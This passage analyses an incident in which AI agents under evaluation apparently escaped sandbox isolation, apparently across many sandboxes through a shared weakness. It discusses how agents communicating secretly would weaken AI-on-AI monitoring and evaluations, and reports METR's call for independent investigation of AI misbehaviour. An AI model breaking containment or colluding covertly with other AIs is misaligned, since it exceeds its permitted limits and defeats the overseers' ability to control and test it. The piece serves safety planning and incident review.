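One such incident disproves the assumption that agents always stay isolated, which no number of uneventful tests could have proved. Even if isolation failed in 3% of evaluations, 100 evaluations would have about a 5% chance of passing without a failure. The incident also shows why planners should not count 1,200 sandboxes as 1,200 independent barriers. If each had a separate 1% chance of failing, about 12 would fail, and the chance of hundreds failing together would be practically zero, so the sandboxes must have shared a weakness.

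Other parts of a safety plan may also assume that agents under evaluation stay isolated. If agents can share information, a test of one agent's ability may measure what a group can do. Using some AIs to monitor others is less safe if they can communicate secretly. Planners who wrote down isolation as a separate assumption could now search their plans for everything that depends on it. The incident makes the April review's optimism about control look out of date, although the review was written three months before the attack.

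Whether the failure was bad luck or a bad decision depends on what OpenAI knew beforehand. METR's summary mentions earlier incidents during training, but the investigation focused mostly on the week in July. A fuller review would examine whether those incidents should have led OpenAI to doubt its sandboxes, and what it had planned to do if the sandboxes failed.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of AI misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. It mainly wants to know what motivated the agents and how those motives arose in training. A plan review would also need company records showing who assumed the agents were isolated,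 what evidence they had, and when they last checked.
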